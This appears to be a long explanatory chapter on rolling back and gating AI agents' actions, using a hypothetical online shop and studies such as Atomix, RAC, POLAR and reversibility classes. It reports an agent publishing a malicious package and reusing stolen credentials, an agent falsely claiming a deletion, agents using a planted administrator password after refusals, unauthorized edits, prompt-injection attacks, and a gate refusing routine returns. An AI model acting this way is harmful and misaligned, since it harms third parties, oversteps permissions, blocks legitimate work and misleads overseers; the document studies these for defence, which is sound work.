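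Aire extends this to several web services that call one another. It can spread a repair from one service to the next even if some are offline at the time. *Asynchronous Intrusion Recovery for Interconnected Web Services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) reports that Aire recovered from four realistic attacks. On a question-and-answer website, Aire used 19% to 30% more processor time and stored 6 to 9 KB per request. At that rate, a shop with 100,000 requests a day would store less than 1 GB a day. According to *Automated intrusion recovery for web applications* (2013), a doctoral thesis covering both systems, a repair takes a fraction of the original running time if the attack affected only a few requests. The shop could use Aire to correct the courier company's records only if the courier company ran it too.

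Busy websites handle many requests at once, which makes it hard to tell which request changed which file or record. *Ancora* (2025) isolates the full sequence of operating-system calls triggered by one malicious request, without invasive changes to the application.

### Tests on files, Git, SQLite and browser drafts

Restoring a single text file can raise the same difficulties as restoring a whole server. In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a file. The first restores a saved copy of the whole file. The second does this only if nobody has edited the file since the agent did. The third is a three-way merge, which uses the saved copy to remove the agent's edit while keeping later ones. Waghmare and Sufi also propose a scale for how reversible each tool's actions are.

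| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original text returns | Original text returns | Original text returns |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work is lost | No undo; a person must decide | Agent's edit goes, colleague's stays |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work is lost | No undo; a person must decide | No undo; a person must decide |

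In a fourth scenario, the system couldn't save a copy beforehand, so it withheld the agent's edit. The tests used four versions of the text, for a total of 48 observations, and the results were the same for every version. The merge is the best of the three methods for text, though the tests didn't include simultaneous edits.

Waghmare and Sufi made another 32 observations with Git and SQLite, using 16 scenarios and two texts for each. To undo a commit (a saved change) in Git, they used a command that moves the branch back by one commit. If a colleague had committed after the agent did, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's. The colleague's file was still on disk, so the colleague could have committed it again. Checking first that the latest commit was the agent's prevented this error, but left a person to undo the agent's commit.

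The usual undo failed on the pending merge for a different reason. It restored everything except Git's markers, one of which identifies the commit being merged in while a merge is unfinished. Finishing the merge deletes this marker, and moving the branch back doesn't recreate it. If a developer then commits the restored files, Git will record the commit as an ordinary edit rather than a merge, and may later try to merge the same changes again.

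SQLite left behind its numbering table, which records the highest row number used so that no number is reused. More worryingly, when someone else added a row to the agent's new table, deleting the table erased that row, yet the database then matched its starting state exactly. An administrator who checked only for a match would have called the restoration perfect.

SQL, the language of most databases, has a ROLLBACK command, but it didn't help here. The agent's tool had already committed each change by the time it reported back, so there was nothing left to roll back. What did work was saving the old value beforehand and writing it back on one condition. For one of the shop's orders, this might look like:

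```
UPDATE orders SET number = 'A-1041'
WHERE id = 1041 AND number = '77120'
```

Here 77120 is the number the agent assigned. If a colleague has since changed it, the last condition fails and the command does nothing. In the tests, this method kept every later edit, including edits to the same row.

They also tested what happens to a half-written draft when an agent closes a browser tab. They ran 112 cases in three browsers and repeated each one. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor, which has buttons for bold and italics, was lost in all three. If the page saved the draft in the browser's local storage after every change, the full draft came back in all three. Whether closing a tab can be undone therefore depends partly on the page.

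### Sagas

Most of these methods can't reach the courier company's computers. A common method for long tasks, including those that involve several organizations, is the *saga*, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in 1987. They wanted to avoid long database transactions, because a transaction takes effect either completely or not at all and can hold up other users while it stays open. A saga breaks the task into short transactions that each take effect immediately, and pairs each one with a compensating step. If a step fails, the compensations for the completed steps run in reverse order, since later steps may rely on earlier ones.

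Suppose the shop's agent had organized its move as a saga with four steps:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rent a database from the host and copy the orders into it with new numbers | Delete the database and end the rental |
| 2 | Book 40 courier pickups under the new numbers | Cancel the pickups |
| 3 | Switch the website to the new database | Switch it back |
| 4 | Email 200 customers their new numbers | Send a correction |

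Steps 1 and 2 succeed, but step 3 fails because the website can't connect to the new database. The saga should now cancel the pickups and then delete the database. The courier company's service accepts 25 cancellations and then stops responding, which leaves 15 pickups, or 14 if the 26th request went through before the connection dropped.

If the program deletes the new database despite this failure, drivers will arrive to collect 15 parcels under order numbers the shop no longer has on record. It would be better to postpone the deletion and keep retrying the cancellations. Retrying is safe only if repeated requests do no harm, for example if the courier company doesn't charge a second cancellation fee. If the service stays down, someone at the shop can phone the courier company to cancel.

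The shop could also complete the move. If the administrator repairs the connection and switches the website over, the remaining pickups will have valid numbers again, and only the 25 cancelled ones will need new bookings. This makes sense if the move was a good idea that hit a technical fault, but if the new numbers were the mistake, the shop has to go back to the old ones.

The available compensations also depend on timing. If the drivers collect the parcels at two and the service recovers at three, the shop can no longer cancel the pickups and has to compensate another way, such as by paying for the parcels' return. Nobody has received an email, because the step with the weakest compensation came last. Others can also see a saga's unfinished work, which a single transaction would hide, so the courier company may have planned its routes around all 40 pickups before the shop cancels any.

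### Holding effects back

A programmer can write a saga's steps in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the runtime (the software that carries out the agent's tool calls) has to work out what to undo. It has less to undo if it can delay some of the calls' effects.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents a runtime that does this. The runtime gives each tool call a number, called an epoch, and groups calls into transactions. For each resource, such as a file or a table, it keeps a *frontier*, the epoch up to which work on that resource is finished. A transaction can commit, making its changes permanent, only when the frontier of every resource it touches has reached the transaction's epoch. Suppose the shop's agent edits a file of addresses in epoch 5 and its sub-agent edits the same file in epoch 6. The sub-agent's edit stays hidden until all work on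 the file up to epoch 6 is complete.

Atomix can hold back local file writes completely. Calls to outside services usually have to run immediately, so Atomix compensates for them if the transaction fails. It tries a failed compensation up to three times and then logs it for a person. Emails and payments need separate approval before they go out.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on 30 tasks from each of three benchmarks and made 30% of tool calls fail. They estimate real failure rates at 1% to 10%. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

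| Tasks | Atomix | Snapshot and retry | Compensation without retry | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using websites (WebArena) | 57.2% | 53.2% | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| Using a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 37.0% | 37.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Customer service (τ-bench) | 53.5% | 41.0% | 7.7% | 0.0% |

The two weak methods could not retry a failed call, so most of the gap probably comes from retrying. Snapshots did about as well as Atomix on two of the benchmarks.

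Atomix had a much clearer advantage in a separate test with emails. In 600 runs with two emails each, it held back all 1,200 emails that should not have gone out. Without protection, all 1,200 went out. Snapshots, which rolled back only the agent's side, made the outside effects worse. With them, 1,351 emails went out because restored agents sent some of their emails again.

Atomix takes 7.7 microseconds per step, which is negligible next to tool calls that take a tenth of a second or more. But the prototype runs as a single program and keeps its record of completed requests in memory, so a crash could lead to duplicate requests. If an agent hangs, everything else that needs the same resource has to wait. Someone also has to write an adapter for each tool, specifying what the tool changes and how to compensate for it.

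The frontier shows that earlier work has finished but doesn't show whether it was correct. In the shop's case, Atomix would have held the 200 emails until the move was complete. The person approving the emails would then have had to catch the wrong numbers before they went out.

### Replaying the log in reverse

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) lets each effect happen immediately and records every tool call in a log. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault seems temporary, then uses a language model to find another tool. If neither works, it works backward through the log and runs the compensation for each completed call. It looks for compensations in the developer's settings and the tools' own descriptions. If neither lists one, it uses a language model to find one. A settings entry might pair "book flight" with "cancel flight" and specify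 that the cancellation needs the booking's confirmation number.

The comparison included SagaLLM, which plans the whole task in advance, with a compensation for each operation. After a failure, it undoes completed operations in reverse order. Perera and colleagues had to modify its published code to get it to run, so its scores may not reflect the original system. They also tested ordinary LangGraph agents, with and without instructions on how to recover. Three of the tasks had failures that the instructions didn't mention. In one, machines broke down temporarily and the agent had to retry. In another, they broke down permanently and the agent had to give up without leaving side effects. In the last, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the other two. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Flash,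 with results for the stronger GPT-5.4 in brackets.

| System | Temporary breakdown | Permanent breakdown | Third booking fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph agent | 0 (0) | 0 (3) | 0 (0) |
| The same, with recovery instructions | 3 (3) | 0 (3) | 0 (0) |
| SagaLLM | 1 (1) | 2 (0) | 1 (0) |
| RAC | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 2 (0) |

RAC did best overall, but each task was run only three times, and a stronger model did not make RAC more reliable at cancelling the flights. With Gemini, RAC averaged 15 compensations on that task, when two would have been enough. In an extra test of the permanent breakdown with no limit on its resources, SagaLLM replanned ten times and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up.

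On easier customer-service tasks, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded in at least 97% of runs, compared with 45% to 90% for the ordinary agent. A run counted as a success if the system either finished the task or declined it without leaving side effects. RAC was faster than SagaLLM on airline and retail tasks. On telecom tasks, it took 58 seconds, compared with 32 for SagaLLM, and used 76% more tokens, the units of text by which providers usually charge.

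If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this because stopping at every such tool would block harmless operations like printing a line of text. But the tools with no compensation also include those whose effects are hardest to undo. If the shop's mail service has no tool for unsending or correcting an email, RAC would treat sending the 200 emails as having changed nothing, and could report a complete rollback. RAC handles a failed compensation more sensibly, by stopping and reporting the error. In the saga with the courier company, the new database would therefore survive until somebody had dealt with the pickups.

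STRATUS also undoes actions in reverse, but in smaller units. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), it works in short transactions, each with a checkpoint, and uses a severity score to determine whether to keep a transaction or have an "undo agent" reverse it. This limits how much can go wrong between checks, as long as the damage affects the score. An email with a wrong order number wouldn't affect a score based on server health.

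Adding compensation can also make agents worse at completing their tasks. Kang and colleagues tested a simplified version of SagaLLM's method with six models on airline, retail and telecom tasks. Compared with no safeguard, it raised the average score in 7 of the 18 combinations of model and task type and lowered it in 11. The two models with the best overall scores without the method scored lower with it on all three types of task. The scores measure whether agents finished their tasks, not how much harm the method prevented.

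### Restoring the agent itself

Many coding agents have checkpoints that let a user go back to an earlier point in a session. When Anthropic added them to Claude Code in 2025, they covered the agent's own edits to files but not changes made by shell commands, and Anthropic recommended using version control as well. The shop's agent set up the copying with a shell command, so rewinding to a checkpoint like this would restore the script's text but wouldn't affect the sync process, the API key or either database. Similarly, the snapshots in Mohammadi and colleagues' website tests included the page and anything typed into its forms, but not the data on the website's server.

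A restored agent may also repeat requests it has already made, including payments, as Wang and colleagues note. The identifiers that normally stop a repeated request from taking effect twice are less reliable here, because a language model writes its request afresh each time. If the wording changes and the identifier is based on it, the service will treat the repeat as a new request. According to Waghmare and Sufi, ACRFence, a system from 2026, records irreversible effects and uses the record to restrict what a restored agent can retry. It can only do this for effects it recorded.

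Restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't help much if it then makes the same mistake. Wang and colleagues had an AI model read 95 failed runs in full and judge whether restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough. The model judged that it would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, it judged that the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Something flagged an error in 31% of the runs, but the response didn't remove the error in any of them.

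Of the 435 works in the survey by Ding and colleagues, 27 have a rollback mechanism, compared with 269 on retrieving stored information and 200 on writing it. The 27 include three different abilities: restoring an agent's stored facts, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing a committed outside effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues say the figure of 27 almost certainly overstates how many works can undo an outside effect, which is the rarest of the three.

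## Effects that cannot be undone, and how to identify them in advance

Restoring an agent or a database to an earlier state does not take back output that people and programs have already received. Crash recovery researchers ran into this problem decades before anyone built AI agents, and much of their advice is about what to do before an effect leaves the system.

### Output that a system can't take back

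Long-running programs save checkpoints so that after a crash they can restart from the latest one rather than from the beginning. But restarting doesn't take back anything the program has sent out since the checkpoint. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* that a printer can't unprint a character and a cash machine can't recover the money it has dispensed. If a cash machine pays out $100, and the bank's program then crashes and restarts from a checkpoint saved before the withdrawal, the account returns to its old balance but the customer still has the $100.

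The survey treats everything beyond the system as a single "outside world process" that can never roll back. Before sending it a message, the system has to make sure it can recover the state from which it sends that message, whatever fails later, a requirement known as the *output commit problem*. The bank can solve it by saving the withdrawal to disk before the machine releases the cash, which adds a short delay.

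Output commit keeps a system's records consistent with what outsiders have received, but it doesn't check whether the output was right. If the shop's agent had followed the rule, it would still have emailed 200 wrong order numbers after saving them.

Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, sorted a database system's actions by whether they can or must be undone. The system doesn't need to undo *unprotected* actions, such as writing to a temporary file. It can and must undo *protected* actions, such as ordinary changes to records, if the transaction fails. It cannot undo *real* actions, such as dispensing cash, once they happen. Gray illustrated the difference with the myth of Theseus, who unwound a ball of string on his way into the Labyrinth, killed the Minotaur and followed the string back out. The string worked as a log that let him undo his entry but not the killing.

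Since nothing can reverse a real action, Gray's method postpones it. The system writes the action on a list and carries out the list only when the transaction commits. Each action has a number, so that a crash halfway through the list doesn't cause repeats.

### Disclosure, responses and lost time

Some effects are irreversible because they disclose information. If the agent emails one customer's home address to another customer, the shop can't make the recipient forget it. The shop can make a disclosed API key useless by revoking it, but it can't do that for a home address or a medical condition.

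Other effects become irreversible because somebody responds to them. A customer with a wrong order number may already have passed it to a neighbor who is collecting the parcel. Programs respond too, often within a second, and other programs respond to those. Inside one database, Gray's method prevents this by hiding a transaction's changes until the transaction commits. Otherwise a second transaction might read the changes and commit, and the system couldn't undo the second if the first failed. The shop can't hide an email from its recipient this way.

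An effect can also use up materials or time. If the agent wrongly cancels a courier pickup on December 23 and the shop can only rebook it for the 27th, the courier's records will look fine again, but the presents will arrive after Christmas.

### A package that was public for about an hour

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which quickly removing the original effect achieved little. Anthropic found the case while reviewing 141,006 test runs. Its model Claude Mythos 5 was working on a security exercise that the prompt described as a simulation without internet access, but the machine was online. Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after roughly an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded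 and run it. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials taken from it to reach more of that company's infrastructure.

Removing the package from PyPI prevented further downloads from there. It didn't delete the copies on the 15 systems or reverse anything those copies had done. It also didn't affect the stolen credentials, which the company had to revoke separately, or the access Claude had gained with them. Each of these effects needs its own cleanup by an owner who first has to find out about it. Even after a perfect cleanup, anything somebody had read with the credentials would no longer be secret.

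Early in the run, Claude noted in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated. A *gate*, a program that checks each proposed tool call before it runs, would not have had to rely on that conclusion. But people configure the gate, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that supplied the test environment knew that the machines were online, so they might well have allowed the agent to publish anything.

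### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi propose classifying every tool call before it runs by how well someone could recover from it. The classes build on their three conditions for exact restoration: the earlier state is fully recorded, the authority to write it back already exists, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The examples below apply the classes to the shop.

| Class | What recovery would take | Example | Suggested policy |
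|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading the orders table | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the earlier state, with all three conditions met | Reformatting dates after saving the old column | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited and predictable cost, that leads to a state the owner accepts as equivalent | Booking a pickup with a small cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
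| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Creating an API key | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would be enough | Emailing 200 customers | Never act alone |

The conditions are enough to classify many effects. If the agent deletes a table that only the database host's staff can restore, the deletion belongs in R3, however good the host's backup is. Anything the agent deliberately sends to an outsider belongs in R4.

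Creating an API key is a less obvious case for R3, because revoking a key takes seconds and the relative reachability penalty for creating one was only 0.045. Waghmare and Sufi put all changes to credentials, access and availability in R3, however easily they can be reversed. They acknowledge that the class mixes two criteria.

If a call has several effects, the worst one determines its class. A call that the software doesn't recognize counts as R4 unless the tool has its own description from a trusted source. The class doesn't cover malfunctions, where a call does something other than what the agent requested. It is also reliable only if somebody has described the environment correctly, which didn't happen in the PyPI case.

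### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help compile a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 tools that only read information in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4, the least reversible class. R4 contains 57% of the 203 tools that do more than read information. These are draft judgments about what each tool can do, so they don't show how often agents do irreversible things in practice.

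Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, left two unrated for lack of evidence, and agreed with the registry on 75 of the other 148.

| Registry's class | Tools rated | Sufi agreed | Sufi rated higher | Sufi rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

The ratings mostly agree about tools with no effects and tools with permanent effects, but they disagree about almost every tool that the registry calls restorable (R1). Mistakes are most harmful in this category because the suggested policy lets an agent use R1 tools first and tell someone later.

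The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so it overstates the disagreement across the registry. If each class counted in proportion to its size in the registry, agreement would be about 74% rather than 51%. Neither figure measures accuracy. Sufi helped write the paper and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them.

The disagreement is partly about which effects to count. If an agent edits a shared document and the software automatically notifies the document's followers, the registry's rating covers only the edit. A reviewer who also counts the notification will choose a higher class. Waghmare and Sufi call for clearer guidance on the boundary between intended disclosure and incidental notification.

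MCP tools can carry simpler labels, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels to their own classes for the 481 tools where they could compare the two, and 118 tools got a different class from the one in the registry. If approval were required from R2 upward, using the labels would skip approval for 20 tools that need it under the registry's classes, and require it for 41 that don't. Ten tools that the registry puts in R4 were labelled read-only.

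### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi applied several policies to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to see how often a gate based on the classes would interrupt an agent. In 949 of the runs, the agent's material contained hidden instructions from an attacker. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and they could identify the action responsible in 29 of those 47.

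Their main policy also depends on what the agent did earlier in the session. Once the agent has read any data, the gate treats any call that could send information out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. This includes fetching a web page, because the request itself can carry information to the site.

| Policy | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Attack actions caught, out of 29 |
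|---|---|---|
| Ask only about severe actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask before any change | 1,895 | 18 |
| Classes plus session history | 1,904 | 29 |
| The same, saving copies of private files first | 1,903 | 29 |
| Classes, with web visits as ordinary reading | 1,891 | 18 |

The main policy caught 11 more attack actions than the simple rule of asking before any change, but it made nine more requests. It caught all 11 because it treated web visits as possible disclosures. When web visits counted as reading, the five classes caught no more than the simple rule. The result is therefore a good reason to watch what an agent sends out while it appears to be only reading, but weak evidence for using the five classes.

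The classes also didn't reduce the number of interruptions. The main policy would have made about 1.6 requests per harmless run. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without any request. Saving copies of files before editing them turns some edits into R1 actions, but this removed only one request from the harmless runs.

The study replayed recorded runs, so no agent paused and nobody approved or refused anything. A real refusal might have changed the rest of a run, which the replay couldn't show. The tools in the recordings also weren't in the registry, so Waghmare and Sufi had to classify another 106 tools. They don't claim to have measured any harm prevented.

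### Searching for a way back

Instead of looking up a class, a gate can look for the steps that would undo a proposed action. This is the method of POLAR, the system by Kang and colleagues. For each kind of task, a person writes down which tools undo which others and gives each entry a confidence weight *w* between 0 and 1. Before the agent changes anything, POLAR searches these entries for a sequence of inverse actions and checks it against the current data. It then scores each step:

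| What the entry records | Step score |
|---|---|
| An exact inverse | *w* |
| An inverse that works only under some condition | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| A compensation | *w* × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for something like a fee |
| Something used up for good | 0 |
| An effect outside the system | 0 |

The score of the whole sequence π is that of its weakest step u:

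φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in π

POLAR refuses the action if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. Suppose the shop's agent plans to create an account and book a courier pickup. Deleting the account scores 1. Cancelling the pickup has a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, so it scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and POLAR allows the plan. If a higher cancellation fee raised the loss to 0.20, the score would be 0.76 and POLAR would refuse. Adding an email to the plan would reduce the score to 0.

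Taking the minimum prevents several steps that are easy to undo from offsetting one that can't be undone. But it also gives 40 pickups the same score as one, although cancelling them all would cost 40 fees.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on the same 18 combinations of model and task type as their simplified SagaLLM, with 150 attempted runs of each. Compared with no safeguard, POLAR raised the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, in 8 of them. On airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, but the two that had scored highest without POLAR got worse. Even the gains are hard to credit to the search, because weak agents may have benefited simply from being stopped from making changes. The airline entries contain no unconditional exact inverses, so when Kang and colleagues allowed only those, POLAR behaved almost like a program that refuses every change. The gain was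 still 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version.

POLAR also never carries out the inverse actions it finds, so a high score is a prediction based on somebody's notes. If the notes omit an irreversible effect, POLAR can approve the action by mistake.

Zhai and colleagues apply a similar idea to the whole set of tools before the agent starts. Their *reversibility ratio* for a task T is

ρ(T) = (tools that change nothing or have an exact inverse) / (all tools available for T)

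If six of the shop agent's eight tools meet this standard, the ratio is 0.75. The formula counts tools, not calls, so the ratio is the same whether the agent sends no emails or 200. Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of *n* steps will include, on average, at least (1 − ρ)*n* actions with unavoidable costs, which would be 5 in a run of 20. This doesn't follow from the definition, though it would hold if agents used all their tools equally often. An agent that reads 19 records and sends one email has taken only one such action.

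The ratio may still help someone choose tools for an agent, since a low value is a sign of trouble later, but it isn't useful for judging a single call. An agent with 19 harmless tools and one tool that wires money abroad has a ratio of 0.95, but POLAR would give the wire transfer a score of 0.

Zhai and colleagues also tested what happens when a user changes their mind partway through a task. Their method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and has no exact inverse. It goes back to just before that action, undoes or compensates for what came after, and continues from there. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, they compared this method with alternatives, including undoing everything and starting again. An AI judge scored the results from 1 to 5.

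| Response to the new instructions | Quality | Steps thrown away |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 1.99 | 0 |
| Continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Know the instructions from the start | 3.79 | 0 |

Going back to the earliest conflict did about as well as restarting and wasted far less work. Both did worse than knowing the final instructions before acting. The tools were simulated and already labeled with the correct reversibility class, which a real shop would first have to work out.

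### When the same tool needs a different rating

Ratings have to depend on a call's *arguments*, the details the agent fills in. The same mail tool can send a note to a colleague or a customer list to a stranger. A database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it may call a function that writes data. The AI that proposed ratings to Sufi classified a browser search tool as harmless because it overlooked an option to save the results to a file. Waghmare and Sufi therefore rate each tool by its broadest effect and lower the rating only for narrowly defined arguments. Their software passed all 738 checks of whether it follows these rules, but the expected answers came from the rules themselves, so the checks don't test whether the rules are right.

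Whether an action can be undone also depends on the agent's permissions. Deleting an order may be R1 for an agent that can write it back and R3 for one that can only delete. Permissions can also change during a cleanup. If the administrator revokes the agent's credentials to stop further damage, the agent can no longer restore anything, and somebody else has to do it.

A rating can also become outdated after the call if a colleague edits the same record or the host deletes the backup. A gate can require the agent to save a copy first, but it can't guarantee that restoring that copy a week later will be safe.

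Earlier actions can also change an action's rating. Fetching a web page is harmless at the start of a session, but the same request may disclose customer data after the agent has read the customer database. Similarly, in Waghmare and Sufi's Git tests, a merge that was already pending made the usual undo incomplete. A gate that checks each call separately would miss both problems.

### Delays, previews and approval

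Once someone has identified an action as irreversible, they can only prevent mistakes before it takes effect. The shop could delay the 200 emails, preview them or have a person approve them, and any of these might prevent the mistake.

A delay only helps if somebody can find the error while it lasts. If an administrator checks the new order numbers within half an hour, holding the emails for an hour will save the shop 200 corrections. If only the customers are likely to notice, the delay doesn't help, because they can't notice an error in an email they haven't received. Some actions can't be delayed. The agent can't postpone booking a courier if it needs the booking number from the courier company's reply. A delay can also do harm, for example if the message warns customers about a delivery that afternoon.

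A *dry run* shows what a tool would do without doing it. In two of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, previewing an edit left the file unchanged. A preview of the emails would show the wrong numbers, but somebody would still have to compare them with the right ones. The data may also change between the preview and the real run, and a preview can't show how people outside the shop will react. If an outside company produces the preview, the agent has to send it the data, and sending it may itself be the disclosure the shop wanted to avoid.

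Human approval brings in someone who may know things the agent doesn't, such as whether a machine is really offline. It works only if that person examines each request. In the replay, about 85% of the successful harmless runs included approval requests. People may start approving requests out of habit when they are this frequent, though the replay had no human reviewers who could show this. Approval also doesn't make an action easier to undo, so an email sent with the wrong order number is permanent even if someone approved it.

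### Harm from reversible actions, and the cost of caution

Reversibility alone is a poor measure of danger. Suppose the agent marks every open order as "on hold" in the shop's internal records. The administrator can restore the old values with one command, but if nobody notices until evening, no parcels will have gone out that day. By contrast, a thank-you note to a customer is R4 and almost never matters. A gate based only on whether the database tool can restore old values would allow the first action and block the second. Waghmare and Sufi similarly note that compensable actions can hurt people before any compensation arrives, and they don't intend the classes to replace limits based on severity or authorization.

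The shop should therefore also consider how much damage an action could do before anyone reverses it. For the orders on hold, limiting how many records the agent can change at once would help more than a better undo command.

Too much caution can also keep an agent from doing its job. On retail tasks, POLAR reduced gpt-oss-120B's average score from 0.455 to 0.213. It blocked 150 of the model's attempts to return delivered items and 103 to exchange them, because POLAR's entries listed these as effects outside the system. Kang and colleagues think that refusing these routine customer service actions plausibly explains the lower score. Nobody labeled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the study can't show how many refusals were mistakes.

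Blocking an action can have irreversible effects too. POLAR also blocked cancellations of pending orders. If a real customer asks to cancel an order an hour before it ships and the gate blocks the request, the parcel will still be sent.

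## Checking that a cleanup is complete

The shop's administrator has stopped the sync process, revoked the API key, written back the old order numbers and sent 200 corrections. The owner asks whether the cleanup is complete. "Yes" could mean any of four things:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The undo commands ran | A success message from each command | A command may have changed nothing, or the wrong thing |
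| The listed items are gone | A fresh look at each item in the system that holds it | The list may be incomplete |
| The system matches a trusted earlier state | A record from before the agent started, which the agent couldn't alter, and a comparison over stated fields | Something may remain in other fields or other systems |
| No effect remains anywhere | A search of every place the effects could have reached, including other companies' computers and people's memories | Nobody can carry out this search |

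A success message is weak evidence that a cleanup is complete. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return a purchase on a shopping site. After submitting the return, it received a forged success message and declared the task finished without checking the order's status.

Checking the wrong place is a similar mistake. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had their own email accounts and computers. One researcher told an agent called Ash a fictional password and later asked it to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so after asking for confirmation it wiped its own email setup, reported "Email account RESET completed" and claimed the secret was gone. Its owner then opened the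 mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there. The researchers were looking for possible failures and didn't measure how often they happen.

### Comparing states

To test whether a system matches an earlier state, the administrator chooses which fields to compare, finds the differences, explains each one and repeats the comparison later.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a test for unwanted changes has to specify which objects an agent may edit, which of their fields may change and whether the agent may notify anyone. A cleanup needs a similar list. The shop's list should include its order records, user accounts, permissions, keys, scheduled jobs and the rules inside each database.

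A program can then do the comparison. It should match records by a permanent identifier, since a restored row may be in a different position, and skip fields that always change, such as the time of the last login. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) does this kind of comparison for 507 simulated business tasks. Its program first checks whether the final database differs from the expected one, then reports which fields differ. It also looks for duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects.

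The shop can't expect an exact match with the backup from before the move, because customers and colleagues kept working. Someone has to explain each difference. Suppose the comparison finds these:

| Difference from the backup | Explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 61 new orders | Customers placed them, and the payment company has matching charges | Keep them |
| 14 changed prices | A colleague's edits, which appear in the change log | Keep them |
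| 3 orders with the agent's numbers | Something wrote them after the restoration | Find out what is still writing, then restore them |
| A database user that nobody recognizes | None yet | Investigate before calling the database clean |

The administrator would have found the three orders correct if the check had been made an hour earlier. The administrator should therefore repeat the comparison after any scheduled copying would have run, after a restart and after the last lease has expired. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), official US guidance, likewise recommends monitoring computers for changes from their secure settings.

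### How the chosen fields decide what "clean" means

Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models on simulated office tasks and compared the whole database before and after each run. In one task, the agent had to wait for a board to approve an irreversible change. Three of the models made unauthorized edits in a total of 20 runs. In 18 of these, they edited fields such as the description or closing notes but not the change's status. The benchmark's own checks covered the status but not those fields, so they scored all 18 runs as successes.

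A restored database can also pass a check when the cleanup is incomplete. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) applied 22 scripted mistakes to four database systems, then restored them from backups and recovered every protected row. But if the mistake had created a new administrator account in MySQL or MariaDB, the account survived, because the backup covered only the application's data. Someone who compared only the rows would find nothing wrong with those databases, yet anyone with the new account's password could still do anything in them.

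Checking only some of the rows can also miss damage. Kaya and colleagues also tested live agents, using small models that run on a laptop, and tracked every fiftieth row. In a task about a failing sales report, agents deleted untracked orders in 19 of 612 runs without deleting any tracked ones. A comparison can also exaggerate damage. When one agent renamed the orders table, the scoring program counted the table as lost, although every row was intact.

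Comparing only the changes made under the agent's own account would be risky. In 106 runs with restricted permissions, an agent found an administrator's password that the researchers had planted in the data. It used the password in 24 of those runs, usually after the database had refused a request. Searching the log for the agent's account name would miss anything it did as administrator.

### Removing known items or rebuilding

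After a break-in, security teams face the same choice between removing everything they know the intruder left and replacing the whole machine. In July 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released a planning tool with guidance on both (*Eviction Strategies Tool Released*, 2025).

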